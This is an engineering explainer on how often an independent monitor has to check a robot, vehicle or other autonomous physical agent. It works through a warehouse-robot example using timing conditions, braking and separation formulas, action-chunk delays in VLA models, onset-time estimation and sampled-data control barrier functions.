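# How often to check an autonomous agent that acts in the physical world

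## What a checking interval is and what it depends on

A checking interval, usually written T, is the time between successive checks on an autonomous agent, which may be a robot, a vehicle or the controller of an industrial plant. The agent's monitor is a person or program that can stop it, correct it or hold its actions. At each check, the monitor observes the agent and decides whether to intervene. The monitor does not observe the agent between checks, so a fault that starts just after one check has the whole interval to cause harm. A shorter interval leaves less time for harm but uses more computing power and attention.

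One example is a wheeled warehouse robot with an arm, working in aisles that people also use. It drives at 1 m/s, detects obstacles up to 2 m ahead and brakes at 2 m/s². The brakes take hold 0.3 s after an observation, because the computer first has to process the sensor reading, decide and send the command. The monitor, a program on a second computer, reads the sensors once at each check and then either lets the robot drive on or orders it to brake.

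Suppose a check reveals a pallet in the aisle. During the delay, the robot continues at full speed and travels 1 m/s × 0.3 s = 0.3 m. Braking at 2 m/s² then takes 1/2 = 0.5 s and, using v²/(2a), another 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m. The robot therefore stops 0.55 m and 0.8 s after the observation. Its response time, the time from the observation that reveals a fault to the moment the agent is in a safe state, is 0.8 s. A safe state is a condition the agent can hold without causing harm. For this robot, that means standing still with its load supported, so stopping the wheels is not enough if a crate is sliding out of its gripper.

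In the worst case, the pallet comes within range just after a check. The robot then has 2 m of clear floor and needs 0.55 m to stop, so it can travel 1.45 m before the next check. At 1 m/s that takes 1.45 s, so an interval of up to 1.45 s is short enough for the pallet, ignoring sensor errors and any allowance for them.

People require more frequent checks because they can walk towards the robot. ISO 13855, the international standard for positioning safeguards around machinery, starts from the speed of approach multiplied by the system's overall response time, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives 1.6 m/s as the figure for walking. The latest edition also covers mobile machines that people may approach from an unknown direction, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024). At walking speed, a person covers 1.28 m during the robot's 0.8 s response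 time. Add the robot's own 0.55 m and only 0.17 m of the original 2 m remains. The robot and the person would close that distance in 0.065 s, which becomes the allowable interval, down from 1.45 s. Halving the robot's speed to 0.5 m/s raises the interval to 0.43 s, because the robot stops sooner and the person has less time to approach. Slowing the robot near people may well be easier than building a monitor six times as fast.

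### Three rates that are easily confused

Engineers quote several rates for one robot. The command rate is how often the motors receive a new target. The consultation rate is how often the AI model that plans the movements receives a fresh observation and issues new instructions. The checking rate is how often something independent of that model observes the robot and can overrule it.

The parts of a single agent can run at very different rates. In the humanoid robot of *HANDOFF* (2026), the hardware tracks joint targets at 500 Hz (500 times a second) and the controller issues actions at 50 Hz. The vision-language model that locates objects runs at 0.1 Hz, or once every ten seconds, and the reasoner that splits an instruction into tasks runs at 0.001 Hz, or about once every 17 minutes. All four rates belong to the agent's own planning and control, so a buyer who learns that a robot "runs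 at 50 Hz" still does not know how often anything checks it.

The gap between how often a robot's motors receive commands and how often the robot consults its model is widest in robots that run on large neural networks. Many of these networks are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a vision-language model encodes the images and the instruction, and a second component predicts the next sequence of movements. One pass through such a model takes 50 to 300 ms according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), while joint motors need a new target every 20 ms or less. Designers therefore use action chunks, which are short series of movements that the model issues at once and the robot carries out before consulting the model again.

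Chunks last long enough to matter for safety. The VLA model π0 predicts 50 movements at a time. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot carries out 16 of them at 20 Hz, which takes 0.8 s, or 25 at 50 Hz, which takes 0.5 s, before the model plans again. *ForceFlow* (2026) compared several learned controllers at a fixed 30 Hz command rate and found that the time between consultations ranged from 0.38 s to 3.34 s. New images that arrive during a chunk do not change the planned movements unless something interrupts it. If a model of this kind steered the warehouse robot, the robot would drive 0.8 m on a single image at π0's 20 Hz setting. With the 3.34 s cycle, it would drive 3.34 m, well beyond its 2 m sensor range.

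*Neuro Inspired Robotics* calls the policy "blind" for this stretch. The joint servos (the fast loops that hold each motor on target) keep working, but they resist any disturbance, even when they should yield. A worker who leaned on the arm mid-chunk might feel it push back.

Even the first movement of a new chunk is based on an old image, because the world changes while the model computes. According to *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025), the observation behind any movement is at least as old as that computing delay, and it is older still for later movements in the chunk. With a delay of 100 ms and five movements of 50 ms each, the last one starts 300 ms after the camera took the picture. Wen and colleagues measured the effect on performance using simulated arms that handled objects moving at 0.1 m/s, a tenth of the warehouse robot's speed. A delay of 100 ms cut success from 71.5% to 40.5%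 in one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. They attributed the loss partly to outdated images and partly to the pauses in which the arm waits for its model.

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the command rate from the consultation rate more cleanly. They slowed a simulated arm's control loop from its usual 20 Hz to 5 Hz. Because the VLA model OpenVLA-OFT issues eight movements per chunk, the time between consultations rose from 0.4 s to 1.6 s, and success fell to about 10% of the model's normal rate. When they kept the motors at 5 Hz but consulted the model every 0.4 s again, success recovered to about 80% of normal. Most of the drop therefore came from the longer gaps between consultations rather than the slower commands.

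Consulting the model more often takes more computing and creates more joins between chunks that the model generated independently, as *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) notes. If two neighbouring chunks don't match, the arm jerks.

Consulting the model again is different from checking its work. A model that has mistaken a crouching worker for a box may make the same mistake on the next image, whereas a check can let a person or a separate system catch it. A check can also happen before a batch of movements ends. In one mode of *RoboMATCH* (2026), a system for coordinating robot arms, software tests a set of conditions before every physical step in a batch and stops the batch if it finds an anomaly. The software therefore checks more often than the model is consulted. It is only partly independent of the model, however, because the model chooses the thresholds that trigger the interruption.

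Checks can also be less frequent than consultations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a fast test for erratic movement with a vision-language model that checks video for lack of progress. The video monitor can run less often because a robot that is only failing to make progress seldom needs to be stopped immediately. One robot may therefore have several checking intervals, each suited to a different kind of fault.

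### Why physical action is different

A supervisor of ordinary software can usually suspend a process between two instructions, but the warehouse robot needs 0.55 m to stop. Braking accounts for 0.25 m of that, which grows with the square of speed, so doubling the robot's speed to 2 m/s would increase the braking distance to 1 m.

Stopping can also do harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that no response is universally safe, since an immediate halt may be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. Gao and colleagues describe a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride and falls. They also list the three kinds of stop in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1: category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power, and category 2 stops it and keeps the power on. If a robot's gripper needs power to hold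 a crate, a category 0 stop could drop the crate on someone's foot. The monitor needs information about which stop leads to a safe state, and the response time should include the time that stop takes.

The checking interval also depends on whether mistakes can be undone. An operator can restore a corrupted database from a backup, if one exists, but can't restore a crushed hand or a broken vial. Some software actions are just as final, such as publishing a private document, but in physical work the problem is routine. Gao and colleagues distinguish restarting the software from recovering the physical state: even when nothing has broken, the robot can reload its saved plan but has to look at the scene again before it can trust that plan.

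*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires that detection and response together take less time than a detected hazard needs to become unrecoverable, and it asks designers to state the monitor's period, the stopping time and the response latency. The wait for the next check and the response that follows must together fit within the hazard onset time, which is the time from the start of a fault or wrong action to the harm if nobody intervenes.

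### The longest safe interval and the cheapest one

Two bodies of theory deal with the choice of T, and they answer different questions.

Sampled-data control theory concerns controllers that observe a system only at certain instants and typically hold their command constant in between. Applied to checking, it can be used to find the longest interval at which the system still stays inside its safe region. The procedure in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Taylor-Lagrange Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) tries candidate intervals from longest to shortest and keeps the first feasible one. The system must stay inside the safe region at every moment, including between observations. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (2025) notes that meeting every constraint at the samples does not guarantee meeting them in between. A safe interval does not always exist. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control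 Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a short enough interval is safe under certain assumptions, including that the controller can still influence the system at the edge of the safe region. A robot sliding on spilled oil violates that assumption, and checking more often would not help it.

Inspection theory comes from reliability engineering, which typically deals with equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. Joseph Keller gave its standard definition of the best checking schedule in 1974, in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*: the one that minimises the cost of checking plus the expected loss from an undetected failure. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* models this as a fixed cost for each check plus a further cost for every unit of time between a failure and its detection. This model suits a leaking valve, where the loss grows steadily until someone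 finds the leak, but it fits a collision poorly, because there is no loss until the robot hits something and a large loss from then on.

The longest safe interval is an upper limit. The cheapest interval balances two expenses and can be shorter or longer than that limit. For the warehouse robot and the pallet, the limit is 1.45 s. If a check costs almost nothing, the cheapest interval might be 0.1 s, and the operator should use it. If each check occupies a paid employee, the cheapest interval might be 10 s, in which time the robot would cross its whole sensor range five times. The operator cannot accept that interval, however much money it saves. The remaining choices are to slow the robot down, find a cheaper monitor, or keep people and pallets out of its way. For slow wear in the wheel bearings, the limit may be weeks, and cost can decide the interval.

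Setting the interval for a real machine therefore begins with the hazards and how much time each one leaves before harm. That time and the machine's dynamics determine the longest safe interval, which may change from moment to moment as the robot speeds up or a person comes near. After finding this limit, the engineer looks for the most economical interval within it. Actions that nobody can undo need a check before the action instead of at a fixed time. The engineer next corrects the figures for monitors that are slow or sometimes wrong, and looks for harm that periodic checks miss, either because an act is short enough to fit between two checks or because damage builds up over many steps that each look harmless. Finally, the engineer writes down the whole schedule and tests it on the machine.

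## Working out how much time there is before harm

Safety engineers were estimating the time from fault to harm long before robots ran on neural networks, and two branches of engineering have their own names for it.

In chemical plants and other industrial processes, the time before harm is called the process safety time. The term comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000) explains it as the time between a failure in the equipment or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. Carmakers use the fault tolerant time interval from ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) gives its definition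 as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. For a car that accelerates without a command, *FTTI* (2024) uses 500 ms as an example.

Definitions of the time before harm differ in where that time ends. Brown's ends at the hazardous event itself, while the one quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* ends earlier, when the preventive action has to be complete. The engineer should use the earlier endpoint. If a robot begins to tip over while lifting a crate, no motor command can save it once it has passed its balance point, although the crate may take another half second to land.

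The starting point for the measurement also varies. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, measures from when a reading reaches the level that triggers the safety system, because nobody may know when the original failure began. A speaker on Kenexis's functional safety podcast finds the standard definition only partly helpful for specifying equipment and describes plans for a new term, "maximum equipment response time". Anyone who takes an onset time from another engineer's document should first check which two events it was measured between.

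### The timing condition

A fault may begin just after a check. The monitor then has no chance to notice it until the next check, a time T later, and the response takes a further time R. If the harm comes at time H after the fault, the monitor prevents it only if

T + R < H.

Analog Devices gives the same condition for industrial safety systems, where T is the interval between diagnostic tests. Texas Instruments (2023) applies it to car microcontrollers. Some of their protective mechanisms are always on, but software runs others periodically, and those must detect and respond to a fault within the fault tolerant time interval. If the car in the 500 ms example needs 300 ms to cut its engine power, its checks must be less than 200 ms apart.

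Sensors sometimes give a wrong reading, so many monitors act only after several bad readings in a row. The first bad reading can come as late as T after the fault, the second as late as 2T and the nth as late as nT. The condition becomes

nT + R < H.

If the monitor waits for three readings before it intervenes, the car's checks must be less than 67 ms apart. A monitor that checks three times as often but waits for three readings is no faster than one that acts on a single reading at the original rate. The extra checks instead help it avoid false alarms, which are interventions in runs that would have ended well anyway.

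The number of readings a monitor needs before it acts can depend on how bad the reading is. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a British refinery with a steam system that overheats if its cooling spray fails. Its engineers proposed two temperature thresholds. Above the lower one, the safety system would wait before shutting off the steam, to give the ordinary controls time to correct a minor failure. Above the higher one, 400 °C, it would shut off the steam immediately. A robot's monitor could likewise wait for a second reading when a person is far away, but stop the robot on the first when the person is close.

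Some faults produce no symptoms at first. PTQ therefore divides the process safety time into the time before a reading reaches the threshold and the time left for the response. Suppose a crate starts to slip in a gripper and will fall after 2 s, but the camera cannot detect the slip for the first 0.6 s. If the robot needs 0.8 s to set the crate down, 0.6 s remains for the checking interval.

R is easy to underestimate. *Interlock System Response Time*, a forum post about plant controllers, lists the delays that make it up: sensing, filtering the signal, reading the inputs, running the program, waiting out any timer that screens noise, sending the output and fully moving the valve or brake. If several controllers take part, their communication and program cycles count as well. If the noise timer does the same job as the n readings an engineer has already counted, adding it would count that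 delay twice.

Analog Devices adds up the maximum of each delay and reports that IEC 61784-3, the standard for industrial safety networks, accepts measurements only as a plausibility check on that total. By contrast, according to Pilz, ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, lets engineers measure a new machine's response time ten times and use the highest result. Ten trials suit a mechanical brake better than a busy computer, because a delay that occurs once in a thousand stops has only a 1% chance of appearing in ten trials. A large neural network used as a monitor may have no known maximum computing time. A watchdog timer can set a limit by putting the machine in a safe state if a signal doesn't arrive on time.

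The monitor can also break down. Brown explains that when a safety function relies on a single channel, with no backup, IEC 61508 requires its self-tests to find a fault quickly enough to reach a safe state before a hazardous event. Analog Devices notes that the interval between self-tests matters less with two channels, because the second can still stop the machine, but this depends on the second channel working. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) recounts how a failed level sensor at the Buncefield oil depot in England kept an alarm silent while a tank filled. The independent switch that should have shut off the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

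### How speed shortens the interval

For the warehouse robot at 1 m/s with a pallet 2 m ahead, H is 2 s and R is 0.8 s, so the timing condition requires an interval of less than 1.2 s. The earlier calculation gave 1.45 s. The results differ because H is calculated as if the robot kept going at full speed, but once it brakes, it takes longer to reach the pallet. For any response that reduces the danger before it is complete, the timing condition is safe but stricter than necessary, and a calculation with distances gives the exact limit.

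Let d be the distance at which the robot detects an obstacle, v its speed, L the delay before the brakes take hold and a the braking rate. In the worst case the robot travels vT before the next check, vL during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking. The total must not exceed d:

vT + vL + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

Dividing by v gives the longest interval:

T ≤ d/v − L − v/(2a).

Speed appears twice. A faster robot reaches the obstacle sooner and also needs longer to stop. With d = 2 m, L = 0.3 s and a = 2 m/s², the limits are:

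| Speed (m/s) | Time to reach the pallet, d/v (s) | Delay, L (s) | Braking term, v/(2a) (s) | Longest interval, T (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 3.57 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.65 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2.3 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.575 | none |

Doubling the speed from 1 to 2 m/s cuts the interval to about a seventh. At about 2.29 m/s, the delay and the braking use up the whole 2 m. Above that speed the interval is negative, so even continuous monitoring would stop the robot too late. The robot would have to slow down, sense further ahead or brake harder.

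The formula also shows which improvement helps most. At 2 m/s, the interval is 0.2 s. A computer that responds 0.1 s faster would lengthen it to 0.3 s, braking at 3 m/s² would lengthen it to 0.36 s, and slowing to 1.5 m/s would lengthen it to 0.65 s without new hardware.

The delay L can be much longer in a robot that runs on a VLA model. If a stop command has to wait for a 0.8 s action chunk to end, L rises from 0.3 s to as much as 1.1 s. At 1 m/s, the longest safe interval between checks then falls from 1.45 s to 0.65 s, and at 2 m/s no interval is short enough. The monitor's stop command should therefore reach the motors without passing through the model.

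### When a person walks towards the machine

For people who may walk towards a machine, ISO 13855:2024 turns the time available into a distance. Pilz gives its basic formula as

S = K × T + D_DS + Z.

S is the smallest permitted distance between the hazard and the place where the sensor detects a person. It may not be less than 100 mm. K, the speed of approach, is 1600 mm/s for walking and 2000 mm/s for a reaching arm. If 2000 mm/s gives an S above 500 mm, the engineer may recalculate with 1600 mm/s, but S may not then be less than 500 mm.

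In this formula, T is the overall response time, not the checking interval. It runs from the moment the sensor trips until the machine is no longer dangerous, and includes the response time of the safety devices, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. D_DS is the distance that a hand or arm can reach past the safeguard before the sensor trips. Z covers further sources of error, such as measurement uncertainty, reflections and worn brakes.

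DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers' association, gives the example of a camera system above an industrial robot. A walking person covers 480 mm during the 0.3 s response time. The camera can detect objects 55 mm across, which includes an arm from the elbow up, but a forearm and hand can reach 388 mm past the boundary before they are detected. Adding these two distances to 50 mm for position error and 55 mm for object size gives a separation of 973 mm. If the camera detects only objects of 70 mm or more, a whole arm can pass the boundary undetected, and the separation rises to 1450 mm.

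If a monitor reads its sensor only at intervals, the response time must include the longest gap between readings, because a person may cross the boundary just after one. Each extra half second adds 1600 mm/s × 0.5 s = 800 mm to the separation. If DGUV's camera system took a reading every half second and was otherwise unchanged, the separation would grow from 973 mm to 1773 mm. In a crowded factory, the extra floor space may well cost more than a faster monitor.

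When the machine moves too, Pilz adds a term for the distance it travels before it stops. The earlier figure of 0.065 s for the warehouse robot and a walking person included that distance, but no allowance for reach or sensor error. If the robot's scanner needed the same allowances as DGUV's camera, 493 mm in all, the required separation at 1 m/s would be 2.32 m. The sensor range is only 2 m, so no checking interval would be short enough. At 0.5 m/s, a check about every 0.19 s would be enough, compared with every 0.43 s without the allowances.

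According to its scope statement, the standard covers people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 2.4 m during the robot's response, which is more than the robot's whole sensor range. A robot that works in a shop or a hospital corridor needs its own figure for K.

### Estimating the onset time

Distances and speeds are enough to estimate the time before harm for the pallet, but many faults need more work. *Impacts of Process Safety Time on Layer of Protection Analysis* (Barnard and Creel, 2015) reports that engineers often put off or overlook this estimate. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman, 2019) reports that ISO 26262 calls for the interval but offers very little guidance on finding it. AIChE's *2017 Spring Meeting and 13th Global Congress on Process Safety*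 (2017) lists methods that range from expert judgement to models built from physical laws.

The simplest calculations use kinematics, the geometry of motion. *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020) starts from the harm to avoid, leaving the lane, and treats loss of steering and unwanted steering as separate causes. Suppose a car is 0.5 m from the lane marking when a fault makes it accelerate sideways towards the marking at 2 m/s². It crosses the marking after √(2 × 0.5/2), or about 0.7 s. If the steering stops working on a straight road instead, the car drifts more slowly and takes longer to cross, so a vehicle needs a separate estimate for each kind of fault.

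For heat, pressure and other quantities that build up, Akintoye and Harrow divide the remaining room by the rate of change:

onset time = (value at which harm occurs − value at the alarm) / rate of change.

One of their examples is a gas compressor with an alarm at 80 °C and a design limit of 120 °C. If the gas warmed by 4 °C a minute, it would reach the limit ten minutes after the alarm. Rates seldom stay constant, so they also simulated each failure, in this case by closing the valve that supplies refrigerant. The simulated times for this and two other failures were well below the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance allows a human operator to respond. An alarm that relied on a person's response therefore could not count as protection, however often the person looked at the screen.

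Simulation is harder for an AI-controlled vehicle, because its software reacts to the fault and may correct it or make it worse. Engineers can inject faults and time what follows. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that corrupts a simulated car's sensor readings, neural networks or computer hardware and measures, among other things, the time to a traffic violation. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a car's driving software compensated for 30 consecutive faults in one run. In another run, 30 consecutive faults held the throttle at its maximum, and the car did not have enough time to stop and reached an unsafe state. Whether the car recovered depended on the number and timing of the faults.

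Which moments are tested therefore affects the estimate. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) reports 5,640 injection experiments and compares choosing the moment at random with choosing situations that a prior hazard analysis had marked as dangerous. It measures the time from the software's alert to the hazard, which is the time a driver would have to react. The onset time also includes the period before the alert, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

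Somebody also has to decide when the hazard begins. Jones and colleagues found that engineers record the time of the fault precisely but judge the start of the hazard subjectively. They propose a score from 0 to 100, calculated from distance, relative speed, acceleration and road conditions, with a fixed threshold for each type of hazard. Choosing the threshold is still a judgement, but every test for that type of hazard then uses the same one. They set the fault tolerant time interval to the shortest time across the tests, not the average.

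Suppose, for example, that 95% of a robot's faults take 4 s to cause harm and 5% take 1 s. The mean is 3.85 s. Judging by the mean, any interval up to about 3 s is safe if the response time is 0.8 s. For the fast faults, however, the next check must come within 0.2 s. If faults start at random moments and the monitor checks every 1.2 s, it catches only 0.2/1.2, or a sixth, of the fast ones. About 4.2% of all faults then end in harm, and the slow faults, which dominate the mean, have almost no effect on that figure. Halving the interval to 0.6 s lowers it only to 3.3%, and preventing all harm takes an interval below 0.2 s.

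Tests are most likely to miss the fastest faults. If none of 300 independent runs has an onset time under 1 s, up to 1% of faults could still be that fast, at 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the tests resemble the robot's working conditions.

An estimate can also go wrong when conditions change after the tests. A wet floor might halve the warehouse robot's braking rate to 1 m/s². At 1 m/s, the longest interval would fall only from 1.45 s to 1.2 s, which a cautious schedule could absorb. At 2 m/s, a robot that was checked every 0.2 s and had been stopping just in time would hit the pallet at 1.4 m/s. A heavier load, a worn tyre or a software update that raises the top speed can also shorten the longest interval, so each is a reason to recalculate it. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, adds to its definition of process safety time that the safety system should respond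 quickly enough under worst-case conditions.

### How much of the time to use

Process engineers commonly plan for the safety system to detect a problem and finish its response within half of the time available (the process safety time). *Interlock System Response Time* justifies this margin by the uncertainty in the process safety time.

Dearden calls the rule "somewhat arbitrary" and relates the margin to ageing. Valves stick and sensors get dirty, so responses slow over the years. If a response takes half the available time when the equipment is new, the response time can double before the response comes too late. Over ten years, that allows the response time to grow by about 7% a year compounded, or by 10% of the original time each year. Dearden finds these rates disconcertingly high, since equipment that slowed so much would raise questions about its design. He suggests a separate allowance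 for each part instead: 0.5% a year for electronics and other parts that should not slow down, 2% for clean sensors and valves, and 7% compounded where dirt or corrosion is likely and nobody has better data.

The two approaches give very different checking intervals for the warehouse robot. At 1 m/s, the pallet is 2 s away. Under the half-time rule, the wait for the next check and the 0.8 s response must together fit within 1 s, so the interval can be at most 0.2 s. Under Dearden's method, the 0.3 s of electronic delay might grow by 5% over ten years and the 0.5 s of braking by 20%, if brakes age like his valves. The response would then take 0.915 s, leaving up to 1.08 s of the 2 s for the interval.

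Dearden's allowances cover only a response that slows down, not a pallet that the sensor detects late or a floor with less grip than the engineer assumed. The maker of a pressure vessel can state its design limit, but a robot in a shared aisle may have less time than anyone estimated. For a new robot, the half-time rule is the better starting point, though it is crude. The operator can measure the brakes, and Dearden suggests testing more often at first, for example after 3, 6 and 12 months, to find out how quickly the response is slowing. An engineer who has already assumed the wettest floor, the heaviest load and the slowest computer has less reason to halve the result, because that would allow for much of the same uncertainty twice.

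## How fast a moving system must be sampled to stay safe

The timing condition T + R < H is easy to apply when the danger approaches at a steady speed. But a robot can turn, accelerate or start to fall between checks, so the monitor has to allow for motion it did not observe. Control engineers express this allowance as a safety margin, the distance the machine must keep from the edge of the safe region.

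### The sampling theorem

The best-known result on sampling is the Nyquist–Shannon theorem. If a signal contains no frequencies above B hertz (cycles per second), samples less than 1/(2B) seconds apart determine it completely. Shannon's *Communication in the Presence of Noise* is about how much information a noisy channel can carry, not safety.

The theorem explains how slow checks can mislead a monitor. Suppose the warehouse robot carries a crate on a strap, and the crate swings 20 cm to either side once a second. B is then 1 Hz, so the checks must be less than 0.5 s apart. If the monitor checks every 0.9 s instead, the crate completes nine tenths of a cycle between checks, and the monitor records it at 20, 16, 6, −6, −16 and −20 cm. The crate seems to drift from one side to the other in 4.5 s, when it actually crosses in 0.5 s. Engineers call this aliasing. The crate's top speed appears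 to be 0.14 m/s when it is really 1.26 m/s, and a braking calculation based on the lower figure would be badly wrong. With checks exactly 1 s apart, the crate would seem not to move at all.

Checks frequent enough to satisfy the sampling theorem can still come too late. The formula that reconstructs a signal at a given moment uses samples from both before and after it. That works for analysing a recording, but a monitor has only the earlier samples. Samples taken every 0.4 s are enough to reconstruct the crate's swing exactly, yet the crate can move 38 cm between two checks, nearly its whole range of 40 cm. It could hit someone in that time, and an engineer could reconstruct the exact moment only afterwards.

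The theorem also assumes that the signal has a highest frequency, which is true of a steady swing but not of a snapping strap or a sudden wrong command. In other cases, the theorem requires faster sampling than safety does. For a motor housing that vibrates by 0.1 mm at 200 Hz, it would require samples less than 2.5 ms apart, but a monitor that guards a clearance of 5 cm can filter the vibration out. The filter's delay counts toward the response time R.

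### Safe at every check, unsafe in between

Controllers in sampled-data systems hold each command until the next sensor reading, which is called a zero-order hold. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, note that robot controllers often run more than 1,000 times a second, so engineers usually treat them as continuous. A monitor that runs a large neural network twice a second is too slow to be treated this way.

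Holding each command for too long can make a robot's error grow, even if the same correction would work when applied continuously. Suppose a robot has drifted sideways and steers back at 5 cm/s for every centimetre of offset. With continuous correction, the offset shrinks smoothly to zero. If the robot holds each command for 0.1 s, the offset halves with every interval. At 0.4 s, the robot overshoots to the same distance on the other side. At 0.5 s, each overshoot is 1.5 times the last, so an offset of 2 cm becomes 3 cm, then 4.5 cm, on alternate sides. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) notes that held commands can destabilise even a system that was stable without any control, if the correction is too strong or the interval too long.

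A machine can also be unsafe between checks even if it is safe at every check. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 m from the centre of a round work area. It drives past at 1 m/s, holds its heading between checks, and is 1.02 m from the centre at two checks in a row. If the checks are 1 s apart, it passes 0.89 m from the centre, 11 cm inside the forbidden area. If they are 0.5 s apart, it enters the area by about 1 cm, and at 0.4 s it just stays outside. The monitor would miss both violations.

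*Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) shows this effect in a simulation. The robot updated its command every 0.1 s and had to drive round a circular obstacle to a target directly behind it. Its controller used a standard condition that guarantees safety when updates are continuous. The robot crossed the obstacle's boundary when it started out heading straight for the obstacle or 15° to one side.

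Faster sampling makes such violations smaller but may not end them. In *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, a simulated car on cruise control started exactly at its minimum safe distance and broke that limit at every sampling frequency shown. When the controller included an extra term that pushed the car back from the limit, the car kept its distance as long as the sampling was fast enough.

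### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns the safety limit into a single number, h, that a computer can calculate from the machine's state (its positions and speeds). Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, count a state as safe when h ≤ 0, though many other papers use the opposite sign. For the warehouse robot approaching a pallet, h can be the braking distance minus the distance left:

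h = v²/(2a) − d.

Here v is the speed, a is the braking rate and d is the distance to the pallet. While h is negative, the robot can still stop short of the pallet.

Under continuous control, the robot stays safe if it always obeys

ḣ ≤ α(−h),

where ḣ is the rate at which h rises and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the limit, h may rise quickly. Closer in, it has to rise more slowly, and at the limit it may not rise at all.

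If the robot tests this condition only at its checks, the condition may hold at each one and fail in between. Breeden and colleagues therefore subtract an allowance ν, which makes the test stricter:

ḣ ≤ α(−h) − ν.

The right-hand side is now negative in a strip near the limit, so h has to fall there. The width of the strip, measured in h, is the safety margin δ.

The older way to choose ν ensures that the continuous condition holds at every instant until the next check. One version uses ν = LΔT, where Δ is the fastest rate at which the state can change and L measures how sensitive the condition is to changes in the state. The state can move by at most ΔT in one interval of length T, so ν is proportional to T. A steeper α would narrow the strip but also raise L, so δ cannot fall much below the distance the machine can travel in one interval, and halving T only halves that distance.

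Breeden and colleagues' last method requires less. The continuous condition may fail between checks, provided that h itself never rises above zero. At each check, the command has to satisfy

ḣ ≤ −(γ/T)h − ½TM.

M is the largest second derivative that h can have in any safe state under any permitted command, so it limits how sharply the approach to danger can speed up. The number γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how much of the remaining room the machine may use in one interval.

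The proof is short. Let h₀ and ḣ₀ be the values at the check. At a time τ later, h is at most h₀ + τḣ₀ + ½τ²M. Inserting the condition for ḣ₀ gives

h ≤ (1 − γτ/T)h₀ − ½Mτ(T − τ).

Both terms are zero or negative for every τ from 0 to T, so the machine stays safe for the whole interval.

The strip begins where the right-hand side of the condition reaches zero, which gives a margin of

δ = T²M/(2γ).

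Halving the interval now cuts the margin to a quarter. Breeden and colleagues calculated the smallest margin that each method allows for a simulated unicycle, a vehicle with a top speed of 5 that has to steer round an obstacle of radius 10 (in the simulation's own units):

| How the method limits the error between checks | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older bound that grows exponentially with T | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
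| Fastest change of state × T | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Worst change in the condition over reachable states | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Second derivative of h | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

At top speed, the unicycle covers 0.5 units in 0.1 s, which is close to the margins of 0.54 and 0.53 in the table. The second-derivative method needs a margin about a fortieth as wide. All four methods are safe in theory, but a margin wider than the obstacle can keep the vehicle from reaching its target. In simulations at T = 0.1, the vehicle turned away from its target under the widest margins. When Breeden and colleagues added a second obstacle that left a corridor 0.3 units wide, the vehicle got through only with the second-derivative method.

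### A worked margin for the warehouse robot

Suppose the robot brakes at 2 m/s² and can also accelerate at 2 m/s². If it holds an acceleration u, then h = v²/4 − d rises at the rate v(1 + u/2), and its second derivative is u(1 + u/2). This is largest at full acceleration, where u = 2, so M = 4 m/s². With γ = 1, the margin is

δ = 4T²/2 = 2T² metres (with T in seconds).

The required margin grows with the square of the sampling interval, from 2 cm at 0.1 s to 2 m at 1 s.

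Simple mechanics gives the same figures. A robot that starts from rest and accelerates at 2 m/s² for 1 s covers 1 m and reaches 2 m/s. It then needs another 1 m to stop if it brakes at the same rate. After only 0.1 s of acceleration, it has covered 1 cm and needs another 1 cm to stop.

The earlier braking formula allowed 1.45 s between checks for a robot that kept to 1 m/s. Here, the robot may accelerate for the whole interval, so if it stands 2 m from the pallet, it could use up all of that distance after a single check.

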